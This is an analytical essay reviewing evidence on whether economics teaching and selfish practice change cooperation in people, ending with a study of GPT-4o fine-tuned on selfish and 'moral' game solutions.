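Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington, with more complicated results. When students registered online each quarter, the university asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for sensible tuition rates and better financial aid. The records covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011) reports that about 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For Affordable Tuition Now, it was 10 percent of economics majors and almost 15 percent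 of the others.

Bauman and Rose also knew when each student took economics classes. Taking the classes had a significant negative effect on later giving among students who majored in other subjects, but not among those who went on to major in economics. Bauman suggests that the non-majors suffered a "loss of innocence", whereas the majors had either lost theirs in high school or were "born guilty".

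The contrast between majors and non-majors may be weaker than it sounds. A statistically significant fall in giving among non-majors and a non-significant one among majors don't by themselves show that the two groups reacted differently. Majors also had less room to fall, since only one in twenty was giving to WashPIRG in the first place.

It is also unclear whether refusing these donations is uncooperative. Even a generous student who comes out of an economics class doubting that subsidized tuition is good policy has a reason not to give money to a group that lobbies for it. When readers raised this, Bauman answered in Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that the objection was fair for WashPIRG but less so for the tuition group. Zurich's funds are a cleaner test because they help students directly. Students there gave to both funds in about 61 percent of their decisions,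 so most people evidently thought the funds were worth supporting.

Frank and colleagues found men much more likely than women to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the donation studies at Zurich and Washington, women were somewhat less likely to donate than comparable men. Since the sex difference reverses between the two measures, ticking a donation box and cooperating with a partner are probably different enough that an economics course could affect one without affecting the other.

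### A semester of intermediate microeconomics

Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru, Simon Halliday and Samuel Bowles combined the before-and-after design with games for real money. The *Southern Economic Journal* published their article online in late 2023 and in print in 2024. According to Girardi (2024), *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, the sample was 207 of the 295 students enrolled in five classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Four were classes in intermediate microeconomics, which Girardi calls the undergraduate course with the heaviest exposure to models of self-interest. The fifth, a large nutrition class, was the control group. It supplied few participants, only 46 of the 202 students in an earlier version of the analysis.

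Each student completed the same online survey at the start and end of the semester. It used a version of the dictator game with charities to measure generosity, and a trust game to measure reciprocity (how far a player repays good treatment at a cost). Students could also earn money by guessing how others would play, which measured their beliefs without relying on loose opinions about human nature. The rest of the survey covered policy, including regulation, markets, trust in government and immigration.

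At the start, the economics students thought much better of markets than the nutrition students did. They were also a little less generous and a little more reciprocal, but these differences were small and imprecisely estimated. During the semester the two groups changed in much the same way. The team found that the course had little or no effect on generosity, reciprocity or what students expected of other people.

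The economics classes also differed in content, which allows a better comparison than Cornell's two instructors did. Some were conventional, while another followed a "post-Walrasian" curriculum, which departs from the standard theory of competitive markets associated with the economist Léon Walras. Girardi and colleagues estimated β separately for the two kinds of course and found that content made no difference to the results for social preferences. The conventional courses should have had a worse effect if teaching *homo economicus* were what caused the harm.

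The only sizeable change was in a policy view. Economics students became less opposed to the statement that the country should keep out immigrants unless they can be shown to improve the lives of current residents. They shifted by 0.33 standard deviations relative to the control group (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average answer), though most still leaned against the statement afterwards. After a correction for the many questions in the survey, the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Girardi doesn't regard the change as established, and it has no clear bearing on cooperation.

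The study's result for the immigration question gives a rough guide to how large an effect on generosity it could have missed. That estimate had a standard error, a measure of its imprecision, of 0.13 standard deviations. If the estimates from the games were about as precise, a result near zero would rule out a fall of more than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 12 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice that divides students evenly. The guide is only rough because answers in games may well be noisier than opinions. It suggests that one semester of microeconomics did not create anything like the whole 17-point gap that Frank and colleagues estimated in their Prisoner's Dilemma, but could have created half of it.

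A degree also includes many courses, and small effects could add up. If each course lowered cooperation by 2 points, eight could produce nearly the whole gap, but a study of this size would have almost no chance of detecting the effect of one. Students in an intermediate course have also usually taken an introductory one. If their first exposure to the self-interest model changed them, that change would have happened before the first survey and would appear as selection in the analysis.

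Girardi and colleagues offer two reasons why the expected harm might not have appeared, though they don't test either. A single college course may not influence students deeply enough. Or students may learn, along with the model, that markets depend on people who honour agreements and don't steal, even when they deal with strangers. Eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu thought that commerce made people more honest for this reason. Girardi and colleagues also suggest that the selfish behaviour seen after exposures of only minutes may be temporary.

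### Law students with randomly assigned instructors

None of these students were assigned to economics at random. Yale Law School comes close to doing this, because it requires all new students to take the same four courses and randomly assigns them to instructors, who design their own syllabuses. In contracts and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), some instructors emphasize economic efficiency, while others draw on philosophy or history and pay more attention to fairness between the parties.

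Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, classified the instructors mainly by their graduate degrees and analysed the choices of 66 students. Twenty-one had been taught by at least one economist and no humanist, 19 by at least one humanist and no economist, and 26 by neither or by one of each. By the time of the experiment in April 2007, some of the students were in their third year and had finished the courses more than two years earlier.

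The students played a dictator game in which the price of giving changed from round to round. Giving up a token might provide the other person with two tokens in one round and only half a token in another. From 50 such choices, a researcher can see how much a player gives and whether the player favors a larger combined total or equal payoffs. A player who wants the largest total will spend more on giving when it is cheap, while one who wants equal payoffs will spend more when it is expensive, because it then takes more tokens to bring the other person level.

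Fisman and colleagues found that the economics group gave less than the humanities group and responded more to the price of giving. In their statistical model, the economics group spent about 21 percentage points less of its budget on the other person than the humanities group did. The model corrects for the many choices in which students gave nothing, so the difference in actual gifts was smaller. On average, students spent 19 percent of their budget on the other person. Nine of the 21 students in the economics group were completely selfish in every choice, compared with 13 of the other 45 students. When giving was expensive, the economics group kept all or nearly all of the money in 75 percent of choices, compared with 42 percent for the humanities group. When giving was cheap, the economics group did so in 54 percent of choices and the humanities group in 35 percent. The economics group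 was also the most likely to give everything away when giving was cheap, and did so in 11 percent of those choices.

The two changes would have opposite effects on cooperation in a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the pair earns a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore cooperate whatever the other player did. Economics teaching that made students both greedier and more concerned with efficiency might leave their level of cooperation unchanged. The law students never played such a game, so the net effect is unknown.

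Students then made a second round of 50 choices, this time with three options marked on each line: the one with the largest total, the one with equal payoffs, and a midpoint between keeping and giving. They chose the largest total more often than before, but mostly when giving was expensive, so that the largest total meant keeping everything. This pattern was especially strong in the economics group, for whom efficiency may have served partly as a respectable reason to keep the money.

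Random assignment removes the problem of selection into economics, so this study is the best evidence that teaching can shift how adults weigh other people's payoffs. But the study is small and its students volunteered. They had also been taught by only a handful of economists, and were exposed to those teachers' personalities and politics as well as their economics.

### Judges and managers

Much larger studies have examined decisions by people in powerful jobs, but they measure outcomes less closely related to cooperation. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studied American federal judges who attended the Manne program, a two- to three-week economics course whose lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. The course began in 1976, and almost half of federal judges had attended by 1999. The study used 380,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences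 to compare attendees' rulings before and after the course with those of other judges.

After the course, judges used more economic language and ruled more often against regulatory agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. They also imposed longer prison sentences, which fits a theory they had studied there that when catching criminals is expensive, punishing those caught more heavily can deter others cheaply. Judges chose whether and when to attend, so the comparison is valid only if nothing else changed their thinking at about the same time. Ash and colleagues checked that the attending judges weren't already moving in that direction.

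The ideas also spread to judges who had never attended the course. Appeals courts assign judges to panels of three at random, and these judges used more economic language after sitting with a judge who had attended. Those who had sat with an attendee on a regulatory case later wrote more about deterrence in criminal cases. This shows that teaching in one field affected decisions in another, though a judge gains nothing from handing down a longer sentence. The course changed the judges' views about good policy, but it may not have changed their willingness to share money or keep a promise.

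Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied managers with business degrees in the United States and Denmark. Wages fell after these managers took charge of a firm, with no sign that the firm became more productive. This bears more directly on selfishness, since the managers seem to have shared less of the firm's earnings with its workers. But they were acting for the owners, and a manager who believes it is their duty to maximize profit may hold down pay without being personally greedy. A business degree also teaches much besides the self-interest model, so we can't tell from the wage result which part mattered.

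### How much is selection, and how much is teaching

Selection does occur, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for indoctrination. New students at Zurich already differed before they took any university economics, and future business students differed more than future economists. The selection effect is modest, about 3 points in the Zurich donations after adjustment, and the effect of ordinary teaching on cooperation is probably smaller. Conversable Economist describes the evidence that economics makes people selfish as weak, which seems right for a single course. Studies with real money and repeated measurements mostly find no effect distinguishable from zero, though they could have missed small effects that build up over a degree.

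Political views seem to follow a similar pattern. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, a 2026 working paper, uses transcripts from a large state university and the somewhat accidental timing of instructors' teaching. It finds no effect of instructors' party on students' party, although students tend to choose instructors who share their views.

Espín and colleagues offer an explanation for the studies that did find an effect of teaching, but the better-designed studies don't support it. They propose that selection shows up in decisions where expectations about others don't matter, such as donations, while indoctrination shows up in games where players must guess what a partner will do. Girardi and colleagues paid students for accurate guesses about others and found no change in beliefs. The change in behavior at Yale appeared in a dictator game, where players don't have to guess what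 the other player will do. Espín and colleagues' evidence for changed beliefs is also fragile, because it combines a rise in cynicism among economics students with a fall among the others, and neither is statistically significant at the usual level by itself.

The timing of the course explains more. The Cornell classes were introductory, the non-majors at Washington had probably taken only a course or two, and the odd result at Zurich concerned the first semester. Researchers who looked at later courses, as at Amherst, found little effect. Perhaps people react to the self-interest model when they first meet it and then get used to it. The Washington majors don't fit this idea well, because they also once took a first economics class and their giving didn't measurably fall. Bauman suggests that they had already met economics in high school, which would explain the exception, but nobody has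 tested that.

How self-interest is taught may also matter. Microeconomics students mostly use it as an assumption to work out prices and quantities, and can apply it in an exam without approving of it. Yale's instructors were teaching future lawyers how to judge whether a rule is good, and some championed efficiency as the standard. Fisman and colleagues note that their students had heard arguments in favour of the preferences they later showed. Instructor A at Cornell may have come closer to such advocacy than most economics teachers, by stressing that survival often leaves no room for cooperation. The content comparison at Amherst doesn't settle whether advocacy matters, because a course can use the self-interest model heavily without recommending selfishness. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that people who learn the model as a description will become selfish,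 and somewhat more reason to worry about teaching that presents it as the right way to choose.

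## Short experiments that teach or train people to be selfish

In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly choose who gets a lesson in self-interest, which removes the problem of selection. But the lessons last minutes, and researchers usually measure their effects within the hour. In some experiments researchers tell people about self-interest, and in others people practise it by playing games that reward it.

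### Three lessons on a computer screen

*The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) compared lessons that present self-interest as the way to make choices with other lessons about games. At Santa Clara University, 276 students played the ultimatum and dictator games in both roles, a public goods game and a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student then read one of three short lessons, assigned at random, and played all the games again. Students learned no results until the end, when they were paid for one randomly chosen task.

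The selfish lesson had the heading "How to play games such as those you just played". It explained that economists work out how people should decide by assuming that everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their payment. It then applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game, and concluded that a responder in the ultimatum game should accept any offer. A second lesson had the same heading but described how people really play, for example that proposers in a Canadian experiment offered about 45 percent of their money. The control lesson covered how economists design games and set them out on paper. None of the lessons discussed the dictator game or the public goods game, so a change in how people played either of those would mean that a lesson's effect had spread beyond its worked examples.

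| | Discussed in the lesson? | Average before the selfish lesson | Change after the selfish lesson | Change after the control lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer (out of $20) | Yes | $8.76 | −$4.06 | −$0.61 |
| Smallest offer accepted | Yes | $4.37 | −$1.90 | −$0.72 |
| Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | 59% | +23 points | +11 points |
| Dictator's gift (out of $20) | No | $4.89 | −$1.78 | −$0.35 |
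| Public goods contribution (out of $20) | No | $6.99 | −$1.00 | −$0.38 |

The selfish lesson clearly affected proposers and responders in the ultimatum game, as well as gifts in the dictator game. Its effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma was borderline (p = 0.055), and the small difference in the public goods game could easily be chance. The lesson about how people really play made almost no difference compared with the control, except that responders who read it became slightly more demanding. So the effects came from the assumption of self-interest, or the advice to act on it, rather than from reading about game theory in general.

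The fall in dictators' gifts is the most informative result, because a dictator doesn't need to predict what other players will do. Students would give less if they cared less about other people's payoffs. If that is the reason, it is a little odd that public goods contributions barely changed. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest that they may have had too few students to detect a change, or that students didn't see how to apply the lesson to a game with four players.

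Each dollar a student gives up also does more for others in the public goods game than in the dictator game. A dictator gives up a dollar to provide a dollar. In this public goods game, the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it four ways, so contributing a dollar cost a student 62.5 cents and gave the other three $1.125 between them, or $1.80 for each dollar given up. A student could therefore come to care too little about others to give anything as a dictator, but still enough to contribute to the pot.

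Another possibility is that the students were doing as they were told, since they had just read a page on how to play these games. Ifcher and Zarghamee presented everything on screens to limit this problem. They also point out that the same problem exists in real classrooms, where students may take an instructor's assumptions as advice.

The students' earnings give some support to this explanation. Proposers who had read the selfish lesson earned $9.46 on average in the second ultimatum game, no better than the $9.73 in the control group, because responders turned down about a third of their offers. Their responders earned half as much as the control group's responders. A proposer who had only become greedier would probably have offered enough to avoid rejection. These proposers seem to have applied the textbook solution, perhaps because they believed the lesson's claim about what responders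 would do.

Students who had already taken economics or game theory started out more selfish, but the lesson changed them about as much as it changed the others. They cut their dictator gifts by $1.63, compared with $1.93 for the newcomers, and their ultimatum offers by $4.65, compared with $3.48. This counts against the idea, suggested by the course studies, that people react to the self-interest model at first and then get used to it. The lesson can't have been new to these students, but it may have reminded them which rule applied, much as an instruction in a prompt can change a language model's answers without any training.

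### Attitudes to greed and bad news

The experiment in *Economics Education and Greed* (Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2012) measured opinions instead of behaviour. Its 92 undergraduates had never taken an economics course. Each read a short text that praised self-interest, criticised it, or described Malaysia's economy. They then rated, on 10-point scales, how good, correct and moral greed is. The average rating was 4.48 after the favourable text, 3.35 after the critical one and 3.76 after the one about Malaysia.

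Only the gap between the favourable and critical texts was statistically significant. The favourable text raised ratings by 0.7 points compared with the neutral one, too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The texts also did not change how useful students thought greed was for business, or how many good things they could list about it.

The favourable text was also a poor substitute for an economics lesson because it contained no model or analysis. It opened with the "greed is good" speech from the film *Wall Street*, with "greed" changed to "self-interest", and continued with an economist's praise of people who mostly look after themselves. At most, the experiment shows that praising self-interest makes people judge greed less harshly than condemning it does. This is a change in stated values, which the students had no chance to act on.

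In another study, Wang and colleagues measured behaviour with a dictator game. Students in an economics class kept $7.80 of $10, and students in an education class kept $6.26. But the students had chosen their own classes, and most of the economics students were men while most of the education students were women.

Conversable Economist describes a 2012 experiment in which Andrew Molinsky, Adam Grant and Joshua Margolis used a workplace task rather than a game. Executives and managers unscrambled 30 sentences containing either economic words or neutral ones, then wrote letters giving employees bad news, such as a transfer to an undesirable city. Those who had seen the economic words wrote less compassionate letters, according to raters who didn't know which words each writer had seen.

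This task could reveal a change in general character, but the researchers found two reasons for the colder letters. The writers felt less empathy, and they also worried that showing concern would be inappropriate at work. The second reason is specific to the setting, and a manager could set it aside outside work. Conversable Economist adds that the managers would presumably have delivered the same bad news either way.

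In a survey experiment described in PsyPost's *The concept of homo economicus inhibits people's sense of trust*, people exposed to the idea of *homo economicus* reported less trust in others. This suggests a change in beliefs, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone behaved differently.

### The name of the game

People can also change how they play without any lesson. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American college students played a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds, and so, separately, did Israeli pilots and their instructors. Some players heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most of them ended up with fewer points.

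The researchers also asked people to predict what particular players would do, based on the players' reputations. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. The name predicted behaviour better than the reputations, which didn't distinguish players who cooperated from those who defected.

Players probably used the game's name to work out what kind of situation they were in, since reading a name takes too little time to teach anyone to be selfish. "Wall Street" suggests that looking after oneself is normal and acceptable, and that the partner, who has seen the same name, will do so too. The change in behaviour therefore involves players' beliefs about their partner and their sense of what is appropriate. It gives no reason to expect them to be less generous in the next game if it has a different name. Selfish training could have an equally narrow effect if the person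 or model learned only to recognise when selfishness is expected.

Economic terms can have a similar effect. Buchter, Mønsted and Lehmann (2020), in *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm*, randomly assigned people to three explanations of the same Prisoner's Dilemma. One said that game theorists call it rational to maximise your own reward by defecting. Another described mutual cooperation as socially optimal. The third used no special terms. Players had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before playing ten rounds. They believed they faced a new person each round, but the opponent was a computer choosing at random.

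Among the 733 players without an economics background, those who had learned that defecting is "rational" defected clearly more often than the neutral group. Those who had learned about social optimality cooperated somewhat more than the neutral group. Economists who saw the neutral explanation defected about as often as non-economists who had learned the term "rational".

In a second experiment with 200 people, Buchter and colleagues asked players before each round what they expected of their partner and what they thought their partner expected of them. In the first round, 88 percent of those who expected cooperation on both counts cooperated, compared with 11 percent of those who expected defection. The explanations changed how many people held each expectation, but made little difference to cooperation among people with the same expectations. Buchter and colleagues conclude that the terms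 work through social norms, meaning that people do what they think others do and expect of them.

They shouldn't rule out a change in preferences on the ground that it would make expectations irrelevant. A player who values fairness may want to cooperate only with cooperators, and their choice will then depend strongly on what they expect others to do. Some players may also have first decided to defect and then reported that they expected others to defect. Even so, this is the best evidence in these experiments that economic language changes beliefs about others. It fits the trust survey and Gerlach's evidence that economics students expect worse of others.

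Buchter and colleagues also fitted decision rules to the players' behaviour and ran them in simulated populations, using a real network of Facebook friendships among Danish students. As more of the simulated players followed the "rational" group's rule, the population went from nearly complete cooperation to complete defection. The outcome was unpredictable when about 30 percent followed it. This suggests that a modest effect on individuals could matter a lot in a large group. However, the researchers ran the simulation for thousands of rounds with rules fitted to ten rounds of play, so they assumed that the effect of reading a few sentences never fades.

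### Twenty minutes of practice

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had people play games that rewarded self-interest, then tested them in different games. Nobody told the players anything about self-interest, showed them a selfish answer or recommended one. Of all the human experiments, this is therefore the closest to training a language model by rewarding it for the points it earns for itself.

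Players in a laboratory at Harvard first played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against changing partners. The payoffs and game lengths made cooperation worthwhile in some sessions and defection the only sensible choice in others. The moves were labeled A and B.

| | Cooperative environment | Selfish environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
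| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| Chance of another round | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Play in the first experiment | 10 games, 53 rounds | 45 games, 51 rounds |

In the cooperative environment, a player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately but can lose 3 points in each later round, and on average seven more rounds follow. In the selfish environment, the immediate gain is 2 points, and on average only a seventh of a round follows. A defector can therefore expect to lose at most about 0.4 points, so the threat of retaliation can't make cooperation worthwhile. Players learned this quickly, and most cooperated persistently in the first environment and defected persistently in the second.

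Players in the cooperative environment earned more from these games, which might have made them more generous later. Peysakhovich and Rand offset the difference by giving the other group a larger starting sum, so the cooperative group finished the first stage with slightly less money.

In the first experiment, 96 people then played four one-shot games with partners whose earlier play they knew nothing about. They made decisions for every role and saw no results between games. Dictators from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 percent of their money, and those from the selfish environment gave 9.5 percent. Trustees returned 33.7 and 22.1 percent of what they had received, respectively. People from the selfish environment also contributed less to the public good and made lower ultimatum offers, though the effect on offers was smaller. Fewer of them sent their money as investors in the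 trust game, but this was the only difference that wasn't statistically significant. Investors made a yes-or-no choice, which makes a difference harder to detect in a small sample.

Dividing 100 units with a passive stranger is very different from choosing between A and B, so a strategy learned for one kind of payoff table doesn't explain these results well. People from the selfish environment also expected trustees to return less, 33 units out of 150 compared with 48 in the other group. But that can't explain why dictators and trustees gave less, since they have nothing to predict.

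Beliefs about the recipient could still matter, because people may give less to someone they think is selfish, and each dictator knew that the recipient had also played the first stage. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and told the dictators clearly that the recipients had not played any earlier games. Dictators gave 27.4 percent after the cooperative environment and 16.5 percent after the selfish one. Given this result, the most likely explanation is that the first stage changed how much weight players put on others' payoffs, or what they considered appropriate, though Peysakhovich and Rand accept that they can't rule out every explanation based on beliefs. Mood seems not to have mattered, since the groups reported similar moods afterwards.

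A second experiment tested whether 122 people would punish selfishness at their own expense. A bystander could spend up to 20 units to reduce the payoff of a dictator who had shared nothing or a player who had defected, with each unit removing five. Bystanders from the selfish environment spent less. Similarly, Gerlach found that economics students rarely paid to overrule an unfair offer. Peysakhovich and Rand see the lower spending as a sign that practice had changed people's norms, because other research has found that willingness to cooperate doesn't predict willingness to punish on others' behalf. A habit of choosing the generous option wouldn't obviously lead anyone to pay for punishment.

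People from the selfish environment also agreed less with the statement that most people can be trusted, both in the laboratory and online. This is the experiment's closest measure of a change in general character. The statement is about other people's trustworthiness, though responses to it also tend to predict how generous the respondent is. The experiment did not test honesty or whether people would help someone outside a game.

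The effect appeared mainly among people who seemed to rely on intuition. After the one-shot games, players answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the first experiment, the environment clearly affected generosity among the 65 people who made at least one mistake, but had no detectable effect among the 31 who made none. The punishment experiment showed the same pattern. Peysakhovich and Rand think people learn a rule of thumb in the first stage and carry it over unless they stop to think about the new game. This explanation is plausible but not established, because getting a puzzle right may reflect mathematical skill or test experience as well as a habit of reflection.

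The experiment had no group that skipped the first stage or practised something neutral, so it can't show whether the selfish environment made people less generous, the cooperative one made them more generous, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans normally behave like people leaving the cooperative environment, which would mean selfish practice caused most of the difference between the groups, but they didn't test this. Players in the selfish environment also had partners who defected against them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of acting selfishly from the effect of being treated selfishly.

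### Mixed results and fading effects

Experience in one game does not always carry over to another. Peysakhovich and Rand list several experiments with different results. Bohnet and Huck found that people played a one-shot trust game the same way whether they had practised with strangers or repeated partners. Bohnet and Baytelman used communication, punishment and repetition to raise trust, and found that these methods worked almost entirely by changing expectations and, if anything, weakened people's own inclination to trust. Cooper and Stockman gave people experience with rules that emphasised different ideas of fairness, and found small effects that soon disappeared.

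An experiment by Herz and Taubinsky, however, found that experience in highly competitive markets made people much less concerned about fairness in the ultimatum game, and the effect persisted. The type of experience evidently matters, and one experiment is not enough to show that practising selfishness generally makes people more selfish in other situations.

There is little evidence about how long any of these effects last. Ifcher and Zarghamee retested their students in the same hour and leave the question open. Peysakhovich and Rand tested people immediately after less than 20 minutes of practice. They didn't vary the length of the practice, so they can't say whether ten times as much would have a larger effect.

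The best clue comes from two studies they cite, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel. In both, people first played repeated games in which cooperation could pay, and then games in which it couldn't. Cooperation dropped sharply at the switch. People cooperated more in their first decision after the switch than later on, but cooperation soon fell to a very low level, so old habits carried over only until people had some experience of the new game.

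People in everyday life may not get the chance to unlearn a habit in this way. Someone whose workplace rewards selfishness every day keeps practising it, and a single meeting with a stranger gives them little opportunity to adjust. The one-shot games in *Habits of Virtue* had no feedback, so their results show the habit before people could unlearn it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developers stop training it, whatever games it plays afterwards. If selfish training does make a model less cooperative elsewhere, the effect may not wear off with experience as it seems to in people.

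## Models taught from economic texts and worked solutions

Ifcher and Zarghamee gave students a page of worked solutions showing the selfish way to play two games, then observed how the students played other games. Wei Lu, Amit Dhanda, Daniel Chen and Christian Hansen did something similar with a language model in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions to one game, then tested it on that game, two others, and problems about cars and prices.

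### Four hundred worked solutions

The training game was a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example had new payoffs and included an instruction to maximise one's own expected payoff, a description of the game, and a full solution. The moves had neutral names, so the examples never used the words "cooperate" or "defect". One simplified example has these payoffs.

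| First player | Second player | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (cooperates) | West (cooperates) | 81 | 81 |
| Left (cooperates) | South (defects) | 34 | 90 |
| Right (defects) | North (cooperates) | 90 | 34 |
| Right (defects) | East (defects) | 38 | 38 |

A selfish second player always defects, because defecting yields 90 rather than 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 rather than 34 if the first player defected.

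The first player has to forecast what the second will do. The forecast in the solution comes from an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. On average, participants guessed that 28 percent of second players would return cooperation and 11 percent would cooperate even after a defection.

Cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

Defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

So the selfish first player cooperates, because it expects enough people to cooperate in return. If it expected a partner as selfish as itself, it would defect, to get 38 rather than 34. The sample teaches a model to exploit a partner who has already cooperated, but also to cooperate first when that is likely to earn it more.

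Lu and colleagues trained a second copy of GPT-4o on 400 solutions for a "moral" player, loosely based on Immanuel Kant's idea that people should follow rules they could want everyone to follow. This player gives half its weight to its own expected payoff and half to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. In the sample game, it would repay cooperation. By the paper's formula, that lowers its expected payoff by about 1.5 points, averaged over the two roles. But if both players followed the rule, their average payoff would be 81 instead of 62.

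The moral copy also serves as a control, since it had just as much practice on the same game but learned different answers.

### What changed in the games

Lu and colleagues tested each model 50 times on six versions of each game. They simplified the trust game and the ultimatum game so that every decision had two options, such as an equal or an unequal split. The models made decisions in both roles. The first column shows how van Leeuwen and Alger's 112 human participants played.

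| | People | GPT-4o | After selfish training | After moral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: sends money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

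Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 98 percent to zero, but the model had trained on that game, so the fall doesn't show that selfishness spread to other games. The trust game is a better test. Returns fell by 40 points after selfish training and by only 7 after moral training, so the selfish answers probably caused most of the fall. The model also became more pessimistic about whether other players would return money, but that can't explain the fall, because a trustee doesn't need to predict what other players will do.

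The trust game was not really a new problem, though, because the trustee faces the same choice as the second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma once the first has cooperated. In this version, the trustee either shares the money equally or takes a larger amount and leaves the investor with little. A model that had learned to take the larger payoff would have done so every time, but this one still shared the money more often than people did.

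It also returned the money more often when it had to give up more and the investor gained less. It did so in 82 percent of runs when it gave up 40 points and the investor gained 40, but in only 36 percent when it gave up 10 and the investor gained 50. Neither self-interest nor a fixed concern for the investor can produce that pattern. The published trust-game prompt may be partly responsible, because it contradicts itself. It first gives the second player no choice if the first goes left, then lists payoffs in which the second player chooses only after the first has gone left.

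Small details of the training also mattered. In a robustness check, Lu and colleagues left out what they call identity cues, apparently part of the fine-tuning text that told the model what sort of player it was. Without them, the selfish model returned money in only 9 percent of cases and the moral model in 69 percent. They describe the effect of the cues as limited, but the selfish model's training carried over moderately with the cues and almost completely without them.

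In the ultimatum game, the selfish model's equal offers were not necessarily generous, because a selfish player who believed the model's forecast would also have offered half. The model predicted that only 32 percent of responders would accept an 80–20 split. Since both players get 10 points if the responder rejects an offer, an 80–20 offer would earn the proposer about 32 points on average by that forecast, compared with 50 for an equal split. The forecast was much too low, as 88 percent of people accepted such offers.

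As a responder, the selfish model moved away from textbook self-interest. It rejected three-quarters of the 75–25 splits, giving up 15 points each time, whereas GPT-4o had accepted all of them. The moral model became just as likely to reject unequal splits, so the cause is probably something the two kinds of training had in common.

### Skill, habit or selfishness

Lu and colleagues summarise each model's play with a few numbers, including one they call guilt, which measures how much a player dislikes getting more than the other player. It is equivalent to ρ, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff when ahead. They estimated guilt at 0.61 for GPT-4o, well above the 0.24 for people. Selfish training lowered it to 0.22, close to the human figure, while moral training lowered it only to 0.44.

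Lu and colleagues stress that the estimates describe the model's answers but don't explain why it gave them. The test instructions also told every model to choose what it thought would maximise its points, so a model that cooperated less after training may only have become better at following those instructions.

GPT-4o was bad at acting selfishly, even when Lu and colleagues strengthened the prompt and told it to act as a purely self-interested participant. It still reciprocated cooperation every time and returned money in 97 percent of trust games. The tests limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning, so GPT-4o may have cooperated because that was its default answer rather than because it had weighed the other player's payoff against its own.

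Results from o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, support this interpretation. With the standard prompt and no special training, they cooperated in at most 2 percent of decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost never sent or returned money in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, they offered an equal split at most 2 percent of the time and accepted every unequal offer. They behaved much more like *homo economicus* than the model Lu and colleagues had trained to do so. The simplest explanation is that they were told to maximise their points and could work out how.

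The selfish model also seems to have learned a stock answer, "cooperate first, then defect", without learning the calculation behind it. Under the forecasts used in its training, cooperating first is the correct selfish choice in only one of the six Prisoner's Dilemmas in the test, but the model cooperated first in all six, every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that their training data included too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

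So the model did carry a selfish answer from one game to another, but only inconsistently and only to a nearly identical decision. Lu and colleagues didn't run a dictator game or any test in which the prompt left the goal open, either of which could have shown whether the model gave less weight to other players' interests. GPT-4o was also unusually cooperative before training, which left more room for a drop. Across the 25 models compared in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

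### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues then tested the two trained models on dilemmas about self-driving cars, taken from a study of people by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In one, you are riding with either a family member or a co-worker when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can swerve, killing you and your companion, or stay on course and kill the pedestrians. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car programmed to swerve, and how likely they would be to buy one programmed to stay on course.

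| | People | GPT-4o | After selfish training | After moral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, family member on board | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Car that saves the most lives, co-worker on board | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Car that protects its passengers, family member on board | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Car that protects its passengers, co-worker on board | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

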